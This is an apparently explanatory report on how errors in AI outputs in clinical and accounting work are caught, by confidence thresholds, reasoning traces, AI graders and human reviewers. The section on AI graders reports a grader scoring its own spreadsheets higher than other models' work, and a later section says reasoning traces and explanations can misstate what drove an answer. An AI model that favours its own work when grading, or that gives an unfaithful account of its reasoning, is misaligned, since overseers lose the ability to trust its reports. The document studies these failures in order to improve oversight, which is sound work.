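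| 70% | 700 | 80 (11%) | 300 |
| None | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 0 |

At the 90% threshold, the model would have been right in 420 of the 600 cases sent to a person, so most of those reviews prevent no error. With the overconfident Model B, the same threshold would let through all 1,000 answers, including the 200 wrong ones. A threshold should therefore be based on cases whose answers have been checked, not on taking the model's percentages at face value.

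Saenz and others (2026) studied selective answering in an autonomous primary-care service. Sivanathan and colleagues report that the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of encounters above a preset confidence threshold and 87.0% of those below it, so a mismatch was about three and a half times as likely below the threshold. The threshold also filtered out 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the true one, but nearly one in five of these serious misses got through.

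The 96.3% figure applies only to fairly clear cases. The study included encounters that focused on a single problem and ended in a reasonably definite diagnosis, so many of the patients most likely to confuse a model were left out. Agreement with a clinician also doesn't prove that a diagnosis is correct, since the model and the clinician can both be wrong.

Bao and colleagues published a more detailed test in November 2026. They tested a system called Decision2Care on the hospital records of 546 emergency admissions, each with one of 12 diseases. At each step, a model gives a probability for every available option, such as ordering a scan or naming a diagnosis, instead of writing its decision as text. Fixed rules then turn the probabilities into actions. The researchers chose a confidence threshold of 0.70 so that the system would keep about half of the cases and send the rest to a clinician.

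In the main run, the system kept 269 cases and diagnosed 265 correctly (98.5%). It sent 277 cases for review, including 67 of the 71 it had diagnosed wrongly, so a reviewer would have found an error in about one case in four. Without the threshold, the error rate would have been 13%.

Appendicitis accounts for much of this success. The system kept 130 of the 148 appendicitis cases and diagnosed all 130 correctly. For the other 11 diseases, it kept only 35% of cases and got 97% of those right. A hospital with fewer straightforward cases would therefore save less work.

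The team also tested what happens when the record is incomplete or false.

| Record | Correct diagnoses overall | Cases kept | Correct among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 87.0% | 49.3% | 98.5% |
| Patient's history withheld | 59.4% | 35.1% | 97.5% |
| Decisive results replaced with normal ones | 22.2% | 4.2% | 84.3% |

*The first row comes from one run. The others are averages of five.*

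Overall accuracy fell sharply, but the number of confident errors stayed at about four or five per run because the system sent more cases to a clinician. It responded much better than the models Auger and Scott tested, which hardly became more cautious when headache histories lacked detail. However, the falsified records were a fairly easy test, because a normal scan often conflicts with the rest of the record. A false note that fits the rest of the record might not lower the model's confidence at all.

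This detector fails when the system is confident in a wrong answer, which happened four times in the main run. All four cases involved the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas, and in each one a single imaging report had raised the system's confidence from below 0.5 to above 0.7. One patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, but the system never ordered the enzyme tests that help diagnose it. When the researchers added the missing result, the diagnosis stayed wrong but confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to send the case for review. So the system had been too confident partly because it had not looked for evidence against its answer.

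Agreement between repeated runs detected errors about as well as a single probability. Bao and colleagues ran a conventional language-model agent five times per case and kept the 269 cases in which its diagnoses agreed most. These contained three to nine errors, depending on the model, compared with four for Decision2Care. But the five runs cost $103 to $399 for all the admissions, while one run of Decision2Care cost $1.31.

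### Reading the reasoning trace

A reasoning trace might show which step went wrong, unlike a confidence score, which is a single number. But OncoRounds, the blood-cancer benchmark in which models had to request their own test results, shows that a good trace can reveal little about whether the answer is correct.

Braitsch and colleagues scored models' reasoning traces with a rubric developed for judging doctors' reasoning. A trace can earn four points for summarising the case, and two each for the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation and the treatment of alternatives. Of 1,008 traces from 17 models, 91.1% scored at least six out of ten, which counts as high quality. Yet the best model in the benchmark scored only 68.1% overall.

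The paper reports a correlation of 0.56 between each model's average trace quality and its average accuracy across the 17 models, so models with better traces also tended to be more accurate. Differences in trace quality could account for about 31% of the variation in accuracy between models (0.56² ≈ 0.31). The abstract's description of trace quality as "decorrelated" from accuracy is therefore too strong for the comparison between models.

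The abstract is closer to the truth for a doctor who has to judge one answer. Across all 32 models in the benchmark, 48.7% of diagnoses were fully correct in the first round and 41.6% in the last. If the 17 models with traces were typical, at least four in ten traces passed the rubric even though the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete. Between the first round and the last, most models' trace scores rose slightly, while most models became less accurate and requested fewer tests.

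Braitsch and colleagues suggest that a trace can be coherent at each step while the investigation as a whole is inadequate. For example, a model that never asked for the genetic results can still reason well from the blood count. The rubric rewards that reasoning, and nothing in the trace shows that the genetic results are missing. Conversely, *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* points out that a model may name the right diagnosis from memory without grounding it in clinical guidelines or considering the alternatives.

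These trace scores are somewhat uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the benchmark, graded the traces, and a person checked only 50 of them. Two other Claude models were among the three with the highest trace scores, so the grader may have favoured a familiar style.

Traces are also often unavailable. Of the 32 models, 17 produced full traces, six (including the GPT-5 and Gemini models) gave only summaries, and nine gave neither.

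### Does the trace show how the model decided?

A trace can also misstate what produced the answer. Visible answers have the same weakness, and in Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiment they usually left out the statement that had misled the model. Sivanathan and colleagues cite related work by Mayne and others (2025) on counterfactual explanations, which are model-generated accounts of what change to the input would have changed the answer. They conclude that evaluators should score a model's behavior, not its explanations of its reasoning.

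Such explanations are easy to test. If a model says it would have sent a patient home if a blood test had been normal, a researcher can change the result to normal and run the case again. Bao and colleagues ran a similar test, removing one kind of evidence at a time and repeating the diagnosis.

In 37 patients with pancreatitis, removing two enzyme results lowered accuracy by 54.1 percentage points, while removing any other source made no difference. In the 303 patients with a CT scan, removing the scan reports lowered accuracy by 24.4 points. Removing routine blood tests hardly changed accuracy. These results are reassuring because doctors also diagnose pancreatitis largely from those enzymes.

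This method measures what the answer depended on without relying on the model's explanation. It is practical for Decision2Care because a full work-up takes about two seconds, compared with more than 90 seconds for the language-model agents in the study. But if two reports contain the same finding, removing either one doesn't change the answer, so both look unimportant. The method also does not show whether the model was right to rely on a particular result.

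Step-by-step probabilities can reveal some mistakes that a final answer hides. One of Bao and colleagues' patients had a blood clot in the lungs and had previously had their gallbladder removed. From the history alone, the system gave a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder and 0.05 to the clot. A chest scan later raised the probability of the clot to 0.96, so the final diagnosis was correct. But a reviewer who saw only that diagnosis would not know that the system had overlooked the gallbladder removal. A simple rule could have caught this mistake if the operation was recorded where a program could read it.

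### AI graders

An AI grader is a model that scores another model's output. Graders are attractive because expert time is expensive.

In the Kensho study of financial models, Krumdick and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their grader and gave it tools for reading spreadsheets and looking up company filings. When it had only a general description of good and bad work, written by someone without financial expertise, its scores correlated at 0.204 with the experts' grades. With a detailed rubric, the correlation rose to 0.627, still well below the 0.965 correlation between human graders and the lead expert.

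Even with the rubric, the grader consistently scored the agents' work too high. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 83.0%, whereas human graders gave them 70.9% and 61.8%. Part of the gap may come from the choice of tasks, because the grader scored all 25 and people scored only ten. Correlation does not measure this kind of error, because a grader that added 20 points to every expert grade would correlate perfectly with the experts and still pass work that they would reject.

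The researchers also found signs that the grader favoured its own work. Sonnet 4.6 scored its own spreadsheets at 84.0%, slightly higher than those of Opus 4.6. A firm that uses one model to both build and check its spreadsheets could have the same problem.

Graders do better when they have a correct answer to compare with. In OncoRounds, five copies of GPT-5 Mini compared each model's diagnoses and treatment plans with a specialist's reference answers, then voted. Their agreement with the haematologist who wrote the cases was 0.804, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the vote differed from the haematologist's judgement, the vote was more often stricter. This method works for a benchmark, but a doctor treating a new patient has no reference answer to give the grader.

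### Finding errors in financial documents

An AI grader can also search a document for errors instead of scoring it. He et al. built FinED-Bench to test this. It contains 973 documents, mostly in Chinese, with 4,123 errors that GPT-4o inserted and financial experts checked. A model had to find each faulty sentence and name the type of error.

GPT-4o had the highest F1 score of the untuned models, at 48.3%, compared with 63.6% for people. F1 combines recall (R), the share of errors found, and precision (P), the share of flags that were right, as 2PR/(P + R). Recall and precision give quite different results.

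| Type of error | GPT-4o: errors found | GPT-4o: flags that were right | People: errors found | People: flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, such as an impossible date | 79% | 39% | 61% | 83% |
| Financial knowledge, such as a wrong term | 52% | 43% | 45% | 85% |
| Reasoning, such as text that contradicts a table | 57% | 28% | 44% | 85% |

GPT-4o found more errors of every type than people did, but most of its flags were wrong. For every 100 reasoning errors in a set of documents, it would raise about 200 flags, 57 of them right. People would raise about 52, 44 of them right. GPT-4o could therefore be useful as a first reader if someone had time to discard the false alarms. The benchmark somewhat overstates the false alarms, because it counts a flag on a faulty sentence as wrong if the model names the wrong type of error.

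Long documents were much harder. The best F1 score was about 60% on short industry reports but under 10% on bond prospectuses. People are also more likely to miss a contradiction between two pages that are far apart.

The GPT models were tested in May 2025, so current models would probably score higher. Reasoning before answering raised the score of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, from 27.2% to 43.2%. Training it on similar errors raised the score further, to 53.9%, above GPT-4o's. Some of that last gain may come from learning what the errors GPT-4o planted look like, which would help less with mistakes people make.

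He and colleagues left out balance sheets and income statements, because checking them often requires years of earlier data.

### Why several models miss the same error

One way to check an answer is to put the same question to several models and trust the answer when they agree. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes. If three models are each wrong in about 10% of cases and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together in only about one case in a thousand.

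Now suppose that 5% of cases contain a trap that leads all three models to the same wrong answer, and that each model makes independent mistakes in 5% of the rest. Each model is still wrong in about 10% of cases, but all three are wrong in about 5%, fifty times as often as if all their mistakes were independent. When the three agree, they are wrong about 6% of the time, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look reliable.

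Different models can make the same mistakes. Developers train them on much of the same text and with similar methods, so a rare disease that is poorly described in that text may be difficult for all of them. They also receive the same input, so a false diagnosis in a progress note can mislead them all. Using models from different companies may help with gaps in training, but it doesn't correct errors in the patient's record.

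Bao and colleagues' results are consistent with shared weaknesses. They ran their comparison agent with three language models from different developers, and Decision2Care used a fourth model.

| Disease | Cases | Decision2Care | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 148 | 99.9% | 98.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| Pneumonia | 21 | 45.7% | 37.1% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
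| Bleeding around the brain | 7 | 42.9% | 22.9% | 34.3% | 40.0% |

*Share of correct diagnoses, averaged over five runs.*

All four systems were nearly perfect on appendicitis and poor on the other two diseases. Few patients had those two diseases, and the systems may have failed on different patients. Some of the errors could also come from the reference answer, which was the main diagnosis in the hospital record, because a patient with pneumonia and heart failure might reasonably have either listed first.

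A better test counts the cases that every system missed. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) did this for five systems, including Gemini, GPT and Kimi models, and compared the shared misses with physicians' answers to the same cases. If physicians get such a case right, the systems probably share a weakness. If physicians also miss it, the case may be hard, or the record may lack a fact needed to answer it.

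People and models can also fail on the same cases. In another part of their study, Bao and colleagues asked three intensive-care clinicians to predict which of 72 patients would die within 90 days. The agent was wrong about 33 patients, and at least two of the clinicians were wrong about 20 of those. Some of these outcomes may have been impossible to predict from the records, in which case no second reader, human or machine, could have caught the error.

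## What human review achieves in clinics and accounting offices

Automatic checks let some wrong answers through, and hospitals and firms rely on their staff to catch them. Field studies measure how often that works when people are busy and already have an opinion about the case. In a clinic, the reviewer is often the clinician who wrote the plan. The model comments on the plan, and the clinician decides what to change. The clinician can therefore go wrong by adopting bad advice or ignoring good advice.

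### Advice on request in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma. In 2024 the company added a button to its medical records software that sent an officer's notes to GPT-4o and returned advice on diagnosis, tests and treatment. The officer could use or ignore the advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) is a retrospective study of 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024. A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed the records months later.

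The model's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, and only 3.4% of responses contained fabricated or clinically inaccurate statements. In one response, the model misread "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. But the panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8%). Officers adopted the advice fully in 25 of these and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. If partial adoption counts as a miss, officers caught 42% of them, about half the rate assumed in the earlier example of a fifty-step task.

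Safety concerns were far more common in the officers' own first notes, appearing in 547 consultations (37%). After reading the advice, officers removed the risk completely in 67 cases and partly in 51. These results do not support the paper's abstract, which describes the risk as fully removed in all 118. In another 362 cases, the model gave helpful guidance but the officer kept to a potentially harmful plan.

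Agweyu and colleagues calculate that officers acted on 58% of the harmful outputs but only 22% of the beneficial ones. Officers made no changes in 62% of consultations, and a habit of leaving the notes alone, rather than a preference for bad advice, could explain much of both figures. The team audited the harmful outputs rated as major and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing an unsuitable treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer who then changed nothing would count as following harmful advice, while one who changed nothing after the model suggested a better drug would count as ignoring good advice.

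Distrust probably contributed too. In a parallel study, officers said they lost confidence in the tool when its advice did not suit their clinics, for example when it suggested a drug they could not get.

Care became safer in 118 consultations, while officers adopted harmful advice in 67. The study had no comparison group, and officers may have asked for advice mainly on difficult cases. The ratings were also partly subjective, since one physician raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

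### A randomized trial

Penda then changed the tool to read the notes automatically and show a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this version from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have access to the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The researchers counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

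Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). The raw odds ratio, which is the odds of failure with AI divided by the odds without it, was 1.08, slightly in favour of working without AI. After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), in favour of working with AI.

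The reversal probably happened because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. Each clinic had only six or seven officers, so chance left some with a large imbalance. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. An example with invented numbers shows how this imbalance can hide a benefit.

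| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 failures in 3,000 patients (3.0%) | 40 in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 in 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 in 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 in 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 in 4,000 (1.8%) |

AI reduces failures at both clinics, but the AI group looks worse overall because it treated most of its patients at Clinic A, where failures are more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's results fit this explanation, since the individual estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics.

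The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it does not show that AI helped, because the interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop twice that size, from 2% to 1%.

The officers' notes did improve. In a sample of 2,000 consultations, the odds that an expert would find the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI, and the result for treatment plans was similar. But officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the improvement may partly reflect the model's writing. The choice of antibiotics did not detectably improve, although spending on them fell by about 15 cents per patient, and the model cost 4 cents per patient to run.

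Every patient in the trial saw an officer who made the final decision, so the trial measures what the model added to the officer's work. Measuring what the officer's review added to the model's plans would have required giving some patients an unchecked plan, which few ethics committees would allow.

### A thousand red alerts

The trial also examined 1,000 cases in which the model raised a red alert about an officer's plan. The panel judged the model's advice safe and appropriate in 918 of them, neutral in 40 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of the officers' responses unjustified.

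Only 82 alerts were neutral or unsafe, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses involved good advice. Following good advice in full would seldom be a mistake, so the typical fault was to act on only part of it or none of it. Some officers may have had reasons they did not record, such as a patient who could not afford a test.

A manager might respond by telling officers to obey red alerts. Officers who did so would act on good advice far more often, but they would also carry out all 42 unsafe recommendations. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much damage the unsafe ones would do.

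### Harm too rare for the trial to detect

During the trial, 27 patients were hospitalized and 6 died. An independent review attributed none of these events to the AI. In the AI group, 14 patients died or were hospitalized, compared with 17 in the other group. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the true effect could be anything from a 70% reduction in the odds to almost a doubling.

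The risk may be above zero even though the trial found no injuries. If the tool seriously injures each patient with probability p, the chance that n patients all escape is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With 4,693 patients in the AI group, the trial could barely exclude an injury rate of about 1 in 1,560. The 16 clinics handled 78,366 consultations in the three months of the earlier study, so that rate would mean about 50 injured patients in a similar period. The calculation assumes that the reviewers would recognise an injury caused by AI, which is hard when the model's mistake was to leave something out.

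Comparing two groups takes even more patients. For a rare event with probability p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other, a trial with the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) needs about

7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients in each group. To detect a fall in deaths and hospital stays from 0.4% to 0.3%, that comes to about 55,000 per group, before any allowance for patients who share a clinician. Agweyu and colleagues likewise report that a trial of modest effects on rare events would need more than 100,000 patients.

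Reviewing records is more sensitive than counting deaths because it can reveal dangerous advice before anyone is injured. But a sample of 1,469 consultations has only about a 14% chance of including an error that occurs once in 10,000 consultations. In their retrospective study, Agweyu and colleagues recommend monitoring tools continuously once they are in use, as regulators do with new drugs. That would cover far more patients, but it depends on staff noticing and reporting errors.

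### Fifteen seconds with a report

Hospital specialists may have very little time to check a model's work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a chatbot trial that included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. The chatbot questioned patients before their appointments and gave the specialist a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

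The specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report and rated the reports as useful for coordinating care. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot and 4.4 minutes for those who had not. Staff helped one group of patients use the chatbot, which made no difference to these outcomes. The staff did not review the chatbot's output, so this result is not evidence against human review.

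Tao and colleagues checked whether doctors were simply adopting the reports. A computer program could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had seen a full report from those of doctors who had not. The researchers consider this compelling evidence against direct adoption, but it is weaker than that, because doctors who copied a correct diagnosis would write the same note as doctors who reached it themselves, and a few copied errors among hundreds of notes would hardly affect the comparison. Of the 72 specialists who found the tool useful for decisions, 63 valued its diagnostic suggestions, so the reports presumably had some influence. The trial measured time and communication, and did not track whether wrong suggestions harmed patients.

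*Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* describes newborn wards at four facilities in rural Kenya, where staff used a supervised model for 550 babies. Independent experts rated 75% of the model's recommendations correct and 15% partly correct, leaving about 10% that were neither. In those cases, the babies' safety depended on staff noticing the error, and the accuracy ratings do not measure whether they did.

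A test outside the clinic shows more clearly what happens when a doctor and a program disagree. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw a program's diagnosis and could then change their own.

| When the two disagreed | Cases | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician accepted the program's diagnosis | 395 | 95.9% |
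| Clinician rejected it | 104 | 31.7% |

Across all 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 of their errors after seeing the program's answer and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Professors rejected the program's advice more often than junior doctors did, but were right in only 11 of 26 such cases. Rejecting the advice often led to errors because the program was usually right. It would help more with a model that often makes mistakes, so reviewers need a way to tell which suggestions are doubtful.

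### Accountants and low-confidence entries

Some accounting software gives reviewers such a signal by attaching a confidence score to the category it suggests for each transaction. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied this kind of software in a paper published in the *Journal of Accounting Research*. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms.

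*Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) summarises most of the differences between accountants who used AI and those who did not, and PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* adds the figure for billable hours.

| Measure | Accountants who used AI |
|---|---|
| Clients supported per week | 55% more |
| Billable hours | 21% more |
| Share of working time spent on data entry | 8.5 percentage points lower |
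| Time to close the monthly books | 7.5 days shorter |
| Number of different accounts used to record transactions | 12% higher |

The gains are large, but AI may not have caused all of them. The accountants and firms had chosen to use it, and a well-run firm with many clients might be more likely to do so. Choi and Xie acknowledge this problem in their trial registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), and planned an experiment with about 300 accountants to address it. In a pilot, accountants randomly assigned AI assistance categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without it, which is evidence that AI helps with simple tasks.

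The quality measures in the field data, the number of accounts in use and the speed of closing the books, are less convincing because both could improve while the error rate rose. Moving a staff bonus from "payroll" to "bonuses" makes the books more informative and adds to the number of accounts in use, but moving it to "employee benefits" by mistake adds just as much. Closing the books sooner helps a client but does not show that the balances are right.

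Murray (2025) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* that senior accountants tended to step in when the AI system's confidence fell, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when the software had flagged it as uncertain. Experienced accountants also used AI more for categorising transactions and less for accruals, which record income and costs in the period they belong to and require more judgement.

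Less experienced accountants may trust the AI too much, but CFO Dive quotes Choi and Xie's warning that they may also "under-utilize the AI's suggestions". The Kenyan officers made both kinds of mistake. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants in general tended to follow the software on uncertain transactions, so experience did not fully protect against too much trust.

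*Categorising SME Bank Transactions with Machine Learning and Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) describes a model that chose the right category for 73.5% of transactions overall and for 88.6% of the half in which it was most confident, so it must have been right on only about 58% of the other half. A junior who accepted every suggestion in that less confident half would record about four wrong entries in ten. The correct category was among the model's top two choices 89.6% of the time, so showing both could make the reviewer's job easier.

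Choi and Xie's field data show when accountants intervened, but not what share of errors they caught, because there was no independent check of each entry. A rare, serious misstatement would be hard to find even with such a check, because the 79 firms may not include one and it might not surface until an audit years later. The results also apply mainly to bookkeeping. Murray notes that firms had barely begun to use these tools for audit, tax strategy or valuation, where a single judgement can affect a large sum.

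### Insurance decisions with a clinician behind every denial

The US government is testing a stricter form of review on insurance claims. Since January 2026, patients in six states who have traditional Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older Americans, have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, including spinal steroid injections. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the pilot, known as WISeR, and private companies handle the requests with the help of AI. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial.

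The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when it does not pay a claim. CMS's *WISeR payment methodology* limits the incentive to deny claims by withholding payment for a denial that is overturned on resubmission or appeal. But a company still earns money from a wrongful denial that nobody contests, and it also runs the review that is supposed to prevent such denials.

The clinicians do seem to change many outcomes. In Texas, the company in charge approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Physicians approved about 22 of every 38 requests that did not pass at first. Some of these requests may have only been missing a document, so the initial decisions were not necessarily AI errors. The figures also don't show how many of the remaining 16 denials were wrong.

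The pilot has reduced the use of the procedures it covers. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a *JAMA* study of the pilot's first six months. Spinal steroid injections fell by 7% in the six states and rose by 14% elsewhere, while the other procedures fell by 22% in the six states and 4% elsewhere. Procedures that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, which suggests that the approval requirement caused the fall. But the effect weakened in the second quarter, and the researchers could not tell whether patients who went without a procedure had needed it.

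Evidence of harm is disputed. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) reports widespread delays and denials and accounts of patient harm. The report is based on about 1,000 pages that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing the government. Hanson examined CMS's letters to the companies and concluded that they do not establish that patients lost necessary care. Complaints can show that harm occurs but not how often, because many patients never complain and some complaints are mistaken.

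Delay is better documented, and a clinician's signature does not prevent it. In February, CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. Hospitals in Washington State reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had previously completed in about two. The companies blamed a rushed start, and one said its problems had not affected clinical review, but patients in pain still wait longer for treatment when a correct decision is delayed.

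Outsiders cannot easily check the denials either. For *AI driven pilot program delays access to care for Americans*, Think Global Health asked the companies about the program, and two referred questions about the data to CMS. Independent clinicians could estimate the rate of wrongful decisions by reviewing a random sample of approvals and denials without knowing the original result. They would also need to follow the patients who were refused, since the harm from a missed treatment may appear long after the company closes the case.

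## Why reviewers accept wrong answers, and what helps

A clinician who must sign every denial or a banker who must approve every spreadsheet can stop only the errors they notice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research.

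Field data rarely isolate this bias. In the Kenyan clinics, an officer who left a harmful plan unchanged may have trusted the model or just not edited the notes. Experiments avoid this problem by planting errors in the advice and measuring how people's decisions change.

### Why people defer

One suggested cause is that models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so reviewers can't tell from the style which are wrong. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. Fluency can't be the whole explanation, because radiologists have also followed wrong suggestions that consisted of a single category.

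The effort of checking is probably more important. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. If a program marks a spot on a mammogram, a radiologist can look at the spot. Checking a diagnosis drawn from a whole medical record takes much the same reasoning as making it, and checking a buyout model means tracing thousands of spreadsheet cells. Time pressure makes this worse, as Khera and others warn in an editorial cited in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The specialists in western China who spent 15 seconds on each chatbot report could hardly have verified it.

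A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may also start from it and look for reasons to agree. People do this with human advice too. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers said it came from an AI system or a human expert.

Deferring to a model is often sensible. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases, a doctor is right in 75%, and their errors are independent. Only the model is right in 22.5% of cases, and only the doctor is right in 7.5%, so when exactly one of them is right, the model is right three times out of four. A doctor who cannot tell these two kinds of cases apart will be right most often by always deferring to the model, but will then catch none of its errors.

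### Experiments with planted errors

Sánchez describes an influential experiment by Dratsch and others (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

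| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The loss fell with experience, from about 60 percentage points to 37, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right after a wrong suggestion. The table compares ratings made after correct and wrong suggestions, so part of the gap may reflect help from the correct ones. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of products in clinical use, and no patient depended on the result. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but it did not measure how often experts err in ordinary screening.

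A missing warning can also mislead a reviewer. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also covers, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. But if the effect is real, it is a serious problem for human review of language models' answers, because their most harmful errors are often omissions.

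*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and others, *NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a trial that tested whether training protects doctors against a chatbot's mistakes. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

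Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning rubric, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). Because three of the six recommendations were sound, the loss on the other three was probably about twice the average, or 28 points. The physicians who received flawed recommendations also got their first-choice diagnosis right less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

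The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. It also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced the errors, only that training did not prevent them.

A doctor can agree with a wrong AI answer without deferring to it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The software produced diagnostic suggestions in every consultation, but showed them on screen in some and hid them in the rest.

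When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. About 70% of the agreement with wrong suggestions might therefore have happened anyway, because the case misled both doctor and model. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a large effect. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. The doctors without it were not allowed to look anything up, and at least one author is from Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

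### Do explanations help?

An explanation gives a reviewer something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Some worked alone, and the others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

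| GPT-4's output | Radiologists' gain over working alone | GPT-4's own accuracy | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 75% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 2.5 points (not significant) | 65% for the first choice | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it, so the last column does not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that seeing the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. Much of the gain may have come from GPT-4 itself, which was more accurate when it wrote out its steps. The step-by-step version had no significant advantage in cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally good or bad in every format. But it still had an advantage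 in a regression that adjusted for correctness, so the reasoning may have helped doctors recognise good advice.

Radiologists who received a list of alternatives accepted GPT-4's wrong first choice more often than anyone else. This result is more surprising, because a list ought to discourage premature closure.

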